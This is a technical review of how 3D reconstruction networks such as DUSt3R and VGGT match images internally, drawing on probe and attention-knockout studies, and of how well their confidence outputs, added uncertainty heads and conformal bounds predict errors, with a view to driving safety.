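A probe is a small model that learns to read one chosen quantity from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on images for which they know the right answer, say the depth at each patch, and save the tokens after a certain layer. They then train the probe to predict the depth from those tokens, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is token $i$ after layer $\ell$ and $y_i$ is the true value, training searches for the probe $g$ that minimises

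$$\sum_i \left\| g\!\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right) - y_i \right\|^2$$

The researchers test the probe on new scenes and repeat the procedure for every layer. If the probe's error drops sharply between two layers, the layers in between have probably computed the quantity, or at least converted it into a form that a small model can decode.

A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but not that later layers use it. The probe may also have found a shortcut. In pictures taken from a car, the bottom of the image usually shows nearby road, so a probe could estimate depth passably from a patch's row alone. You, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeVGGT*, correct for this with a second probe that receives only the patch's position, colour and edge strength:

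$$R^2_{\text{resid}} = R^2_{\text{full}} - R^2_{\text{ctrl}}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in depth that a probe explains. If the full probe explains 80% and the simple cues explain 50%, the layer gets credit for only the remaining 30 percentage points.

### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout tests whether the network depends on a piece of information. Researchers set the attention weights of chosen links between tokens to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and compare the output with the original. Suppose a head gives 70% of its weight to the matching patch in the other image. If cutting that link makes the estimated camera pose wrong, the pose depended on the link.

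Removing almost any part of a network can do some damage, so researchers also cut links elsewhere for comparison. A knockout that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other heads may carry the same information. This may happen in VGGT, because *VGGT-Prime* (2026) finds redundancy among the heads that connect its images.

### Matches improve from block to block in DUSt3R

Stary and colleagues examined a small version of DUSt3R that takes images 224 pixels wide. They put three probes in every decoder block: one after self-attention (which works within an image), one after cross-attention, and one after the small network that processes each token separately. Each probe turns one patch's token into a piece of the pointmap. It receives nothing from other patches, so it can't compute the relative pose itself. The training data were 100,000 rendered images of building interiors, and the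 test set was 1,000 image pairs from other interiors in the same collection.

The probed pointmaps, viewed in order, show how the reconstruction develops. The geometry of the first image is mostly present before the decoder starts. The two images have not yet exchanged information, so this geometry must come from single-image cues. The patches of the second image then move into place. For two photographs of a hydrant with a lot of overlap, the rotation was correct after one block, and later blocks adjusted scale and translation. For chairs photographed from nearly opposite sides, this took several blocks. For a tree stump photographed from opposite sides, the alignment was never correct, and Stary and colleagues suspect that the process had settled into a local minimum, as an optimiser can.

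Where the two images overlap, cross-attention shifts the second image's patches towards their matches in the first, which distorts the second image's surface. Self-attention then realigns the remaining patches with the shifted ones. To measure this, Stary and colleagues moved and rotated the second pointmap to fit the true one as closely as possible, so that the remaining error was mainly in its shape. As a share of the error at the start of the decoder, the self-attention layers removed 94%, the cross-attention layers added 11% and the remaining layers added 7%, which would leave about 24%. Cross-attention seems to contribute most to relative pose, and the alignment hides any improvement there, so the 11% increase doesn't mean that cross-attention is harmful.

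In the first cross-attention layer, five of the twelve heads point to candidate matches. Early on, they match patches by appearance or meaning, so a patch on one armrest may be paired with the wrong armrest. Later blocks distinguish the two. The share of correct matches rose from 40% at the start of the decoder to over 60% after six blocks. A match counted as correct if it was off by no more than 16 pixels, the width of a patch. Each layer's figure comes from its best-scoring head, so it somewhat overstates the network's accuracy.

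A classical pipeline can only keep or discard the matches its matcher proposes, whereas DUSt3R appears to revise matches and geometry together. *Déjà View* (2026) describes something similar in a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. For a chosen patch, attention is spread widely at first and narrows onto the matching patch with each repetition, although the network was trained only on reconstruction and camera pose. The evidence is a set of example attention maps, so it doesn't show how often attention settles on the wrong patch.

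Stary and colleagues also looked for an equivalent in DUSt3R of the single relative pose that a classical pipeline applies to every point. In the second decoder block, four self-attention heads draw on the same few tokens whichever patch they are updating, so these tokens could have stored such a pose and distributed it to the patches. When the researchers cut the links from the five most heavily weighted tokens, the pointmap barely changed. They conclude that the network is unlikely to use a global pose.

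That conclusion rests on very little evidence. The knockout covered only one block and one image pair, the hydrant, and the researchers judged the result by eye. The rotation for this pair was already correct after the first block, so a knockout in the second may have come too late to affect it.

In a side experiment relevant to braking, they trained probes to read depth in metres instead of a pointmap without fixed scale. After the last block, the average relative error was 14.9%, compared with 3.8% for depth taken from the pointmap probe, even after they corrected both estimates for scale and offset. They attribute the difference to DUSt3R's features being independent of scale. An engineer will probably not find a distance in metres anywhere inside this network.

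### Epipolar geometry appears in VGGT's middle layers

Bratulić and colleagues studied DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. They probed for the fundamental matrix, which expresses the epipolar constraint in raw pixel coordinates:

$$F = K_2^{-\top} E\, K_1^{-1}$$

$E$ is the essential matrix, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ contain each camera's focal length and image centre. None of the three networks was trained to predict $F$. The probes took as input the camera token in VGGT and Depth Anything 3, and the average of the decoder features in DUSt3R. The images were photographs from three datasets and renderings of synthetic objects from the ShapeNet collection.

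In VGGT, the probe's error drops sharply around layers 12 to 14 and then decreases slowly until the end. A valid fundamental matrix must have a smallest singular value of zero. Although this was not enforced, the smallest singular value fell to roughly 0.00025 of the largest in the same layers, so the probes were probably reading real epipolar geometry rather than fitting the data by chance. Depth Anything 3 behaves much like VGGT. In DUSt3R, the matrix is readable from the early decoder blocks and becomes slightly less so towards the end.

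The last layer of VGGT predictably contains this information, since VGGT derives its camera estimates from that layer and those estimates determine $F$. The sudden change in the middle layers is more informative. Before it, from about layer 10, several attention heads already give their highest weight to the patch that actually matches. VGGT therefore seems to find matches first and then the relative pose, as a classical pipeline does.

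To test whether the pose depends on the matches, Bratulić and colleagues disabled the strongest matching heads at four levels of precision, from whole heads down to individual links between matching patches. They then calculated the epipolar error from the resulting camera poses. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one layer badly damaged the geometry, while interventions on randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. DUSt3R was even more fragile, and the two broadest interventions left it without a valid camera pose in 72% of cases.

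Early and late layers are a weak comparison, though, because the middle layers might be sensitive to any damage. A better comparison would be heads in the same layers that don't match patches. The most precise knockouts partly address this concern because they remove only the links between true matches and leave the rest of the head intact. The error still tended to rise, though less, and for some combinations of heads it hardly rose at all. Bratulić and colleagues think that neighbouring patches supply a substitute match in those cases. They also caution that the disabled heads may have functions other than matching. The knockout tests used five categories of rendered object and no photographs.

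### VGGT also matches patches that are hidden

The white-patch experiment mentioned earlier used pairs of images from 40 synthetic scenes, each showing one object from two cameras 10 to 25 degrees apart. In one image of each pair, Bratulić and colleagues chose random patches whose true match they knew and painted each one white, along with its eight neighbours. They ran VGGT on the clean and altered pairs and counted, for each covered patch, how many of the 384 cross-image heads gave their highest weight to the correct match. If VGGT only compared visible surfaces, this number should have fallen almost to zero, because a white square looks nothing like the part of the object it covers.

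About half of the matching heads still found the right place, and VGGT's epipolar error rose only slightly. The error rose clearly for two conventional methods, which calculate the fundamental matrix from SIFT matches or from those of SuperGlue, a learned matcher. Bratulić and colleagues suspect that VGGT has this ability because it builds on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that learned partly by reconstructing masked parts of images.

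The result doesn't show what information the network uses to fill the gap. VGGT might use the matches of the patches around a white square to place the hidden patch somewhere between them, which is usually right for a smooth object seen from two nearby positions. It might also draw on what such objects typically look like. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the surface under the white squares was always the ordinary surface of the object.

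This ability is usually useful for a car. If dirt on the lens covers part of the van ahead, VGGT can still place the van correctly. A classical pipeline loses its matches in that area and may fail to estimate the pose if too many disappear.

Filling in a hidden part is dangerous when that part is unusual. Suppose a steel beam sticks out 1.5 m behind a lorry, and dirt hides the end of the beam in one of two images. The pipeline can't triangulate the end from one view, so it leaves a hole, which planning software can treat as unknown. VGGT outputs a surface anyway. If that surface continues the flat rear of the lorry, the reported distance is 1.5 m too long, which exceeds the 1 m limit from the braking example. There is no second view of the beam's end to correct the error.

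The experiment also rules out using the number of heads that agree on a match as a safety check, like the inlier count in RANSAC, because a covered patch keeps about half of its agreeing heads in VGGT, whereas it can't contribute an inlier in RANSAC.

### Shuffling the keys, one layer at a time

You and colleagues wanted to make VGGT faster, so they needed to know which layers could manage with less computation. In one layer at a time, they shuffled the keys of all patch tokens at random across all images and left the queries and values alone. A patch that used to draw on its match in the next image then draws on an arbitrary place instead. They measured how much this changes the final output:

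$$CI(\ell) = \frac{\left\| \text{output}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{output}_{\text{clean}} \right\|}{\left\| \text{output}_{\text{clean}} \right\|}$$

A value of 0.1 means the change is a tenth the size of the output. The test used indoor videos from 7 Scenes, with at most 16 images per video, and averaged the results of five random shuffles per layer.

The effect was concentrated in layers 11 to 18. It peaked near layer 15 for the camera output and near layer 14 for depth. Shuffling an earlier layer made no measurable difference, and shuffling a later one made little. Three other measurements pointed to the same band:

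- Probes for depth, surface orientation and pointmaps gained most of their accuracy there.
- Attention was most sharply focused.
- The attention weights had the highest effective rank, so different patches drew on different sources.

This agreement is more convincing than any single measurement, and it fits Bratulić and colleagues' finding that matching is strongest between layers 10 and 16. But $CI$ measures how much the output changes, not whether it gets worse.

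Because layers 19 to 24 looked dispensable in this test, You et al. switched off all cross-image attention in them. The reconstructed surfaces stayed good, but the camera poses collapsed on long sequences. The team then let only the camera token and the four auxiliary tokens of each image receive information from other images in these layers. This worked on short sequences, but on longer ones the estimated camera path drifted from the true one.

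The shuffling test had not shown that these layers were important, probably because it disturbed only one of them at a time and used at most 16 images. An assessor who reads that a layer is redundant should therefore ask which output and how many images the claim covers.

### Unrelated images: available information that the output doesn't fully use

A classical pipeline discards a photograph of the wrong place because too few of its matches pass the geometric checks. VGGT has no such step. *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2025) mixed photographs of one scene with photographs of others and compared their features at every layer of VGGT. The difference between related and unrelated images grew through the layers and was largest in the last one, although VGGT was not trained to tell them apart.

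Unrelated images still make the unmodified network less accurate. On ETH3D, with 14 images of the right scene, the rotation error between consecutive cameras was 6.4° when Han and colleagues added 5 unrelated images and 15.3° when they added 30. They then ran VGGT once, removed every image whose last-layer features were too unlike those of a chosen reference image, and ran it again on the rest. The errors fell to 2.7° and 3.5°.

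VGGT's last layer contains enough information to identify most of the unrelated images, yet those images still distort its camera poses. This is the clearest example of how a probe's findings can differ from a network's behavior. An engineer who had seen only the layer analysis might have concluded that VGGT handles unrelated images on its own.

The filter removed 98.5% of the unrelated images on ETH3D but only 58.6% on RobustNeRF, a dataset of small scenes. Han and colleagues chose the similarity threshold using their other two test datasets, so ETH3D and RobustNeRF are the fairer tests. The unrelated images came at random from other scenes, which makes most of them easy to spot. A warehouse robot is more likely to confuse two identical aisles, and this experiment provides little evidence about that case. For π³, layer 17 separated the images best, and the filter removed fewer of the unrelated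 ones.

### Can the activations show whether two images overlap?

Mapping software must determine whether two images show any of the same surface, a property called co-visibility. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026) estimates this from attention in VGGT's layer 22, which is high on the corresponding part of the other image when the two overlap and stays low otherwise. The system uses this to check whether an image retrieved from its map shows the current place.

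Ziliotto, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *What VGGT Knows About Overlap*, trained a small model on the activations of all layers to predict which pairs of images of indoor scenes overlap. The score is the number of pairs correctly marked as overlapping, divided by the number marked as overlapping in either the prediction or the reference. On the Gibson dataset, the small model scored 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier model built for the task. It scored 0.84 on pairs that shared less than 10% of their view. It consistently relied on layer 17 to recognise pairs without overlap.

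It is less clear how much of this comes from VGGT itself. When Ziliotto and colleagues compared VGGT's features without training anything, the score was 0.50. An ordinary image network trained for the task reached 0.47. The added model has about 7.5 million parameters and was trained on tens of thousands of labelled pairs. It can only use information in VGGT's activations, but raising the score from 0.50 to 0.85 required training that VGGT did not have.

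### Image matching in the newer networks

Nordström, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoMa-Ω*, tested how much information about matching images VGGT-Ω, π³ and Depth Anything 3 contain. They first matched each patch in one image to the patch with the most similar features in the other, which worked badly in the later layers of all three networks. They then trained a probe, consisting of a linear projection and a small decoder, on the same features. With the probe, the later layers did very well and beat DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A failed search for matches therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks the information needed to find them.

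Bratulić and colleagues found that simple feature similarity works best near the end of the original VGGT. The models and matching criteria differ. Bratulić and colleagues accepted a match up to three patches away (about 42 pixels), while Nordström and colleagues allowed 32 pixels. Both groups tested Depth Anything 3 and saw this similarity weaken after the middle layers.

Nordström and colleagues also checked how well VGGT-Ω's depth maps and cameras match points between images. This table compares these matches with those from RoMa v2, a dedicated matching network, and RoMa-Ω, a new matcher the team trained on VGGT-Ω's features. All scores run from 0 to 100.

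| Test images | VGGT-Ω's own output | RoMa v2 | RoMa-Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (RUBIK) | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Extreme changes of viewpoint, lighting or sensor type (WxBS) | 29.0 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Difficult pairs from 100 categories (HardMatch) | 20.2 | 46.5 | 50.0 |

VGGT-Ω does well on the driving scenes but fails on many of the extreme image pairs, even though a matcher built on its features handles those pairs better than RoMa v2. Nordström and colleagues attribute the failures to its training, which mostly used neighbouring video frames that are easy to match. A car would face the harder kind of matching if it compared a night-time image with a map recorded in daylight.

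RoMa-Ω's scores come only partly from VGGT-Ω's features, because a good part of the matching happens in a newly trained matcher with 125 million trainable parameters. In an early version with only a simple output stage on top of VGGT-Ω, 8.7% of matches on ETH3D were accurate to one pixel. Adding a transformer decoder raised this to 34.1%.

### Where the studies agree, and where the architecture matters

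| Study | Networks | Where the effect appears | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stary and colleagues | DUSt3R | Matches improve over the first six decoder blocks | Rendered interiors; knockout on one pair of photographs |
| Bratulić and colleagues | DUSt3R, VGGT, Depth Anything 3 | Early decoder blocks in DUSt3R, middle layers in the others | Rendered objects and three photographic datasets; knockout and occlusion on rendered objects only |
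| You and colleagues | VGGT | Layers 11 to 18 | Key shuffling on indoor video |
| Han and colleagues | VGGT, π³ | Last layer in VGGT, layer 17 in π³ | Photo collections mixed with unrelated images |
| Ziliotto and colleagues | VGGT | Layer 17 | Indoor scenes |
| Nordström and colleagues | VGGT-Ω, π³, Depth Anything 3 | Late layers, but only with a trained probe | Landmark photographs for the layer analysis |

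The best-supported finding is that these networks match patches across images and that their camera poses depend on those matches. Bratulić and colleagues and You and colleagues disturbed VGGT in different ways, on different images, and both found that the middle layers were decisive. The later layers in the table don't contradict this, because whether two images overlap at all is a different question from which patches match, and a network may compute the overlap in later layers.

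DUSt3R matches patches earlier because its encoder processes each image thoroughly before the decoder connects them. VGGT alternates between the two kinds of attention from the start, and the version of Depth Anything 3 that Bratulić and colleagues tested doesn't connect the images until layer 9. DUSt3R's two decoders differ, so its heads match better in one direction than the other, while the heads in the other two networks match equally well in both directions. The pose is easier to locate in VGGT and Depth Anything 3, which have a camera token. DUSt3R has none, and Stary and colleagues found no substitute for it.

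These maps of the layers may not carry over to newer models. Some VGGT-Ω layers connect images only through scene tokens, a design that *ReDT* (2026) calls register attention. In these layers, a patch has no direct link to its match, so there are no matching heads to find or disable. None of the studies in the table ran a knockout on VGGT-Ω. Manufacturers may also shorten a network to fit a vehicle's computer, for example by removing entire layers, as in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026). Someone would then have to locate the matching layers again.

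The causal evidence comes from static scenes, mainly rendered objects and indoor video. Nordström and colleagues used driving images to test VGGT-Ω's output, not its internal computation. Nobody has yet shown whether the same heads do the matching on a wet road at dusk, or how much the model's estimate of an obstacle's distance changes when they fail.

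## Does the network signal when it is wrong?

An assessor could accept a network that is sometimes wrong by 3 m if those errors came with a usable warning, because the car could then brake early or rely on another sensor. DUSt3R, VGGT and most of their successors already output a confidence for every pixel. Several mapping programs discard all points below a fixed confidence, which makes sense only if a given confidence corresponds to about the same error in every scene.

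### What the confidence means

During training, the confidence is a weight on the error. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, give the loss that DUSt3R and its relatives minimise:

$$L = \sum_i \left( C_i\,e_i - \alpha \log C_i \right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the distance between the predicted and the true 3D point at pixel $i$, $C_i$ is the confidence, and $\alpha$ is a fixed positive constant. The first term penalizes an error more where the confidence is high. The second term rewards high confidence, so training can't minimize the loss just by lowering the confidence everywhere.

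Setting the derivative with respect to $C_i$ to zero gives $e_i - \alpha/C_i = 0$, or $C_i = \alpha/e_i$. But the network has no access to its error at a single pixel. It can only learn how large the error tends to be on pixels that look alike, and it gives all of them the same confidence $C$. For $n$ such pixels with a mean error of $\bar e$, the loss is $n\,(C\bar e - \alpha \log C)$, which is lowest at

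$$C = \frac{\alpha}{\bar e}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{\alpha}{C} = \bar e$$

The value $\hat\sigma$ therefore predicts the mean error. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and four similar pixels have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.07, their mean error is 0.03 and the best confidence is about 6.7. Training usually divides each scene by the average distance of its points, so in a scene with an average distance of 20 m, an error of 0.03 is 60 cm.

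The output layer computes the confidence as $C = 1 + e^x$, which is always above 1, so the predicted error $\alpha/C$ is always below $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the predicted error in the 20 m scene stays below 4 m, even if the geometry is off by 15 m.

VGGT's confidence is harder to convert into a distance error. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss, which multiplies the confidence $C$ by both the distance error and the error in slope between neighbouring pixels. The optimal confidence is then roughly $\alpha$ divided by the sum of the two errors, so even in theory $\alpha/C$ includes both. The value of $\alpha$ used for VGGT is also unpublished.

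### The audit of seven networks

Deng and colleagues compared $\alpha/C$ with the actual error for seven released networks on 13 datasets, including the driving dataset KITTI. The comparison covered 168 combinations of network, output and dataset, and almost 28 billion pixels.

The models' confidence ranks their errors fairly well. Within an image, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. VGGT had the lowest median of the seven models, at 0.21. In half of the combinations, the correlation was negative on more than 8% of the images. On those images, keeping only the most confident points would tend to keep the less accurate ones.

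The size of the predicted error is much less reliable. It was off by a median factor of 2.4, and outside the training conditions it was nearly always too small. The table shows the ratio of actual to predicted error for the least and most confident pixels, and the share of errors that fell within intervals meant to contain 90% of them. All values are medians over the datasets.

| Network | Rank correlation within an image | Actual ÷ predicted error, lowest confidence | Actual ÷ predicted error, highest confidence | Coverage of 90% intervals |
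|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 0.49 | 1.26 | 3.22 | 71% |
| MonST3R (for moving scenes) | 0.47 | 1.67 | 3.19 | 50% |
| CUT3R (for image streams) | 0.45 | 1.99 | 7.62 | 40% |
| St4RTrack (for moving scenes) | 0.31 | 2.31 | 6.08 | 40% |
| MASt3R | 0.39 | 2.14 | 15.24 | 29% |
| VGGT (default $\alpha$) | 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.67 | Not computed |

The seventh network, StreamVGGT, was trained on another network's output instead of measured geometry. Its predicted errors were about right when compared with that teacher network's output, and its 90% intervals covered 90% of the teacher's values. Compared with ground truth, however, its actual errors were 2.5 to 3.4 times the predicted ones, because its confidence reflects only how far it is likely to differ from the teacher and doesn't account for the teacher's own errors. VGGT-Ω could have the same problem, since COLMAP produced part of its training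 labels, but nobody seems to have audited that model's confidence.

The highest-confidence column matters most for the braking car, because planning software would rely on those points first. Among MASt3R's most confident points, those with an implied error of 10 cm have an average actual error of about 1.5 m, which is over the 1 m limit.

MASt3R's confidence also exaggerates the differences between points. Deng and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two errors,

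$$\ln \bar e = c + b \ln \hat\sigma$$

where a well-calibrated network would have $b = 1$ and $c = 0$. MASt3R's median $b$ was 0.30, which means that when the predicted error halves, the actual error falls by only about 19%.

### Why the predicted errors are too small

To test whether training had simply stopped too early, Deng and colleagues trained DUSt3R further on CO3Dv2, one of its original datasets. The ratio of actual to predicted error fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates, then stayed close to 1. A new confidence output, trained on two of DUSt3R's datasets, also became calibrated on the frames it had trained on. On held-out frames it was still overconfident, meaning that its predicted errors were too small.

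The formula explains this, because the confidence converges to the mean error on the training data, where a network usually makes smaller errors than on new data. St4RTrack's ratio was 0.98 on scenes from its training set and 6.05 on unseen scenes from the same datasets. More training under the same loss would not fix this.

The way training handles scale also affects confidence. MASt3R's training used two conventions, one that penalises a wrong overall size and one that rescales the prediction before measuring its error. Deng and colleagues attribute 55 to 64% of MASt3R's overconfidence on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, to the difference between these conventions. A confidence trained on rescaled predictions carries no information about a scale error, such as the 2% error from worn tyres in the braking example.

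### A repair with two constants

If the errors follow the fitted line, an engineer can correct the prediction with the same line:

$$\hat\sigma' = e^{c}\,\hat\sigma^{\,b}$$

Deng and colleagues published the two constants for every network and dataset. For DUSt3R on KITTI, a pixel with a confidence of 10 needs its predicted error multiplied by about 2.7. For MASt3R, the factor is about 17 at a confidence of 10 and 6.5 at a confidence of 2. The correction never changes how the pixels are ranked.

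Fitting the constants on half of a dataset's scenes reduced the median factor on the other half from 2.4 to 1.11, and the 90% intervals covered 90.5% of the errors. Constants taken from the other datasets still reduced the factor to 1.35, which is a good result for a correction that takes almost no extra work.

The calibration is unreliable on individual scenes. In a typical combination, only a third of the held-out scenes had coverage between 85% and 95%. Coverage in the rest was too high or too low, and the differences balanced out in the total. At the same confidence, errors can be much larger in one scene than in another, and one pair of constants can't fit both. Fitting a separate factor to each scene, using that scene's own ground truth, brought 87% of the scenes into the range, but a car can't do this because it has no ground truth for the street it is driving down. Scenes also differ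 in how their errors are distributed around the mean, which no single factor can correct.

### VGGT on precisely measured objects

Hillemann and colleagues ran VGGT on 15 scenes from the DTU dataset, which contains small objects and models on a table, photographed by a camera on a robot arm and scanned to within about 0.14 mm. They counted a point as inaccurate if it was more than 1 mm off, and as uncertain if its confidence was below the median. A random confidence score would therefore mark half of the inaccurate points as uncertain.

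VGGT's pointmap confidence marked 61.2% of them, and its depth confidence marked 53.9%, barely better than chance. Only 48.5% of the points that the depth confidence rated as certain were accurate. Hillemann and colleagues suspect this is because converting depth into a 3D position also requires the camera pose, and VGGT outputs no confidence for that.

One scene contains a model house whose windows aren't real glass. VGGT gave these windows low confidence, although it predicted their geometry only slightly less accurately than average. Windows were probably difficult in the training data, so VGGT may give low confidence to anything that looks like a window, whether or not the predicted geometry is wrong. The opposite error would be more dangerous on a road, where the network could put a familiar-looking surface in the wrong place and still give it high confidence.

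The study recommends discarding points with a confidence below 2. This clearly improved the point clouds, but the best threshold for the pointmaps ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 depending on the scene. The theoretical argument for 2 is that below it, $x$ in $C = 1 + e^x$ is negative and therefore meaningless as a weight. This isn't convincing because the loss uses $C$ as the weight, not $x$, and $C$ is always positive. Engineers would do better to treat 2 as a starting value for tabletop objects than as a general rule.

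### Adding a trained uncertainty output

Trust3R, which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trust It or Not*, attached to a frozen MASt3R, replaces the single confidence value with a probability distribution for each 3D point. Its additional output stage predicts a matrix $\Psi$ for the spread of the error in three dimensions, and two numbers, $\kappa$ and $\nu$, that work like counts of supporting evidence. Two kinds of uncertainty follow from these:

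$$\text{noise in the data} = \frac{\Psi}{\nu - 4}, \qquad \text{uncertainty of the model} = \frac{\Psi}{\kappa\,(\nu - 4)}$$

The training loss rewards distributions that give the true point a high probability and penalises large evidence counts where the error is large. In a test on ETH3D, the second quantity ranked the errors best, so the team used it as the score.

To compare uncertainty scores, researchers often remove the most uncertain points first and plot the average error of the rest. AUSE is the area between this curve and the one produced by removing the points with the largest actual errors first, so a perfect score has an AUSE of zero. Trust3R's AUSE was lower than that of MASt3R's own confidence by 41% on the indoor dataset ScanNet++ and by 14% on KITTI. Adding a similar output to VGGT doubled the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error, from 0.32 to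 0.64.

An ensemble of five separately trained models did much better on KITTI, with an AUSE 58% lower than MASt3R's. It took 317 milliseconds per image pair, compared with 81 for Trust3R and 49 for plain MASt3R.

Both scores failed on transparent objects. Zhu and colleagues tested how well the scores separate the area around the edges of glass and similar objects from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, Trust3R scored 0.48 and MASt3R 0.45. A threshold that catches 95% of the transparent area would also flag 88% of everything else, so a warehouse robot couldn't rely on the score near a glass door. The distribution also has only one peak, so it can't express a result like "either 5 m or 10 m", the natural answer for a façade with repeated windows. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the score as a guarantee and recommend additional sensor checks in safety-critical systems.

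### Running the network several times

Engineers can also measure uncertainty without training anything. They slightly change the brightness of the images or reorder them, run the network again, and check how far each point moves. Points that move a lot are probably unreliable.

For 3D points this has a complication, which Mahdi, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *ReVar3R*, work out. The network chooses its own coordinate system in each run. If that system turns slightly, every distant point moves, even though the shape of the scene is the same. Suppose the scale, rotation and position of the coordinate system vary between runs with standard deviations $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_t$, and the point itself varies by $\sigma$ in each direction. The total variance of a point at position $x$ is then approximately

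$$U(x) = 3\sigma^2 + (\sigma_s^2 + 2\sigma_r^2)\,\|x\|^2 + 3\sigma_t^2$$

Only the first term reflects the network's reliability at that point. The middle term grows with the square of the distance. A rotation with a standard deviation of half a degree shifts a point at 24 m by about 30 cm and one at 5 m by about 6 cm, so ranking points by their plain variance mostly ranks them by distance.

ReVar3R therefore aligns every run with the first before it computes the variance. The full method had a lower AUSE than the built-in confidence in 15 of 18 combinations of network and dataset, but it uses labelled data to weight its inputs, which include the built-in confidence. The version without labels had a lower AUSE than the built-in confidence in 11 of 18. On KITTI, ReVar3R's rank correlation with the error was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for the built-in confidence and 0.44 for Trust3R. On ETH3D,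 where the cameras are far apart, ReVar3R's correlation was only 0.13, compared with 0.31 for the built-in confidence.

The method needs nine runs of the network and takes about ten times as long as a single run. It misses any error that the network repeats in every run, and Mahdi and colleagues say that they measure instability, not incorrectness. The alignment step also discards any error in overall scale, so a street reconstructed 10% too large could get a perfect score.

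### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into an error bound with a stated probability. The manufacturer needs $n$ recorded encounters with measured distances. For each one, an engineer divides the actual error by the predicted error and sorts the ratios. To allow a bound to fail with probability $\delta$, she takes the ratio $q$ at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

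in the sorted list. With 99 encounters and $\delta = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest ratio. The bound for a new encounter is $q$ times its predicted error, and

$$P\left(e_{\text{new}} \le q\,\hat\sigma_{\text{new}}\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The proof is as follows. If the new encounter is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ places in the order. It therefore falls in one of the first $k$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$.

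This argument does not depend on how the network works or how good its confidence estimates are, which is a considerable advantage when the model is opaque. Poor confidence estimates only make the bounds wider.

The condition, called exchangeability, is that every order of the recorded and new encounters must be equally probable. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter violates it, and so does replacing the camera or retraining the network. The pixels of one image, like encounters on the same evening, are not independent, so they can't count as 174,048 separate ratios.

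Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all encounters. Suppose 80% of a car's encounters happen in daylight and 20% at dusk. If the bound holds in 97% of the daylight encounters and 62% of those at dusk, the overall coverage is

$$0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.62 = 0.90$$

The 90% guarantee holds overall, but the bound fails in more than a third of the encounters at dusk. An engineer who expects this can calibrate separately for dusk if she has enough recordings, but she can't do so for differences she doesn't know about. Deng and colleagues tried four published refinements that give more weight to recorded frames with confidence values similar to the new frame's, and found no overall gain. Frames with similar confidence values can have very different errors, and telling them apart would require measured distances from the new scene.

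A limit of one failure in a million ($\delta = 10^{-6}$) also requires at least 999,999 recorded encounters, because the position $k$ can't be greater than $n$. With that minimum, the bound comes from the worst encounter recorded. This is fewer than the three million failure-free encounters calculated earlier, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the sets of encounters that the manufacturer might have recorded. An unlucky set can give a bound that fails more often than one time in a million.

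Conformal thresholds work when the error target is modest. *GeoCond* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to score each relative pose from VGGT using seven quantities, such as the overlap between the images and the angle between the viewing rays. On difficult outdoor photographs, it set a conformal threshold to keep grossly wrong poses to at most 10% of those accepted. The actual share was 9.5%, and the system accepted 64% of all poses, compared with 36% when it used VGGT's own confidence. At a target of 5%, it accepted only 38%. The probabilities were specific to the kind of scene used for calibration.

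### Predicting VGGT's pose failures

VGGT outputs no confidence for its camera poses. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) examined whether the network's internal activations contain a usable substitute. They used 903 image pairs from HardMatch, a benchmark of deliberately difficult pairs, such as an aerial photograph and a street view of the same gate. People had marked about 11 matching points in each pair. The study counted a pose as a failure if the median epipolar error of these points exceeded 50 pixels (about 5% of the image width). VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

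The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations after the last layer that connects the images, and tested it on categories of images it had not seen in training. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. The probe reached 93.5%, compared with 79.7% for VGGT's pointmap confidence and 77.7% for a classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs. For the network π³, a probe reached 91.7% and the network's own confidence reached 62.2%.

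The published percentages translate into the following counts when both scores flag about 350 pairs:

| | Probe | VGGT's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, out of 315 | 276 | 215 |
| Failures missed | 39 | 100 |
| False alarms, out of 588 correct pairs | 74 | 135 |
| Wrong poses among the 553 accepted | 7% | 18% |

The probe also works where the confidence is least helpful. Among the half of the pairs with the highest confidence, 12.2% still failed, and the probe's AUC was 90.0%, compared with 69.9% for the confidence. If a stricter system accepted only the half of the pairs with the safest probe scores, 3.8% of those would be wrong.

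So the activations contain evidence of a failure that the outputs don't show. Similarly, VGGT's last layer separates unrelated images from the rest, even though those images still distort its poses. Reading this evidence takes almost no extra computation, since the network computes the activations anyway. But the probe needs labeled failures to train on, and it has to be retrained whenever the network is.

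### Where the probe stops working

VGGT rarely gets a rotation badly wrong on easier images. Srinivasan and Nordström tested it on 1,262 pairs from PhotoTourism, a collection of landmark photographs, and only 1.7% had a rotation error above 15°. The probe identified these pairs with an AUC of 97.5% without retraining, although that figure is based on only 22 failures.

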